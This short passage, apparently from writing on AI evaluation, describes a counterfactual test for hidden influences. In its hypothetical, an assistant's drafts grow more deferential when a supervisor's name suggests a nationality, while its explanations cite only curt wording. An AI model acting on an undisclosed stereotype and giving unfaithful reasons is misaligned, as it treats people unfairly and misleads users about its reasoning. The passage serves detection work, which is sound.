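A tester can look for influences that the assistant's explanations leave out by changing a detail the assistant never mentions. Suppose the drafts become more deferential when the supervisor's name suggests a certain nationality, while the explanations still refer only to the curt wording. The assistant would then be relying on a stereotype it doesn't disclose. The user couldn't spot this from a single draft and a plausible reason, so developers would have to run such comparisons across many messages.
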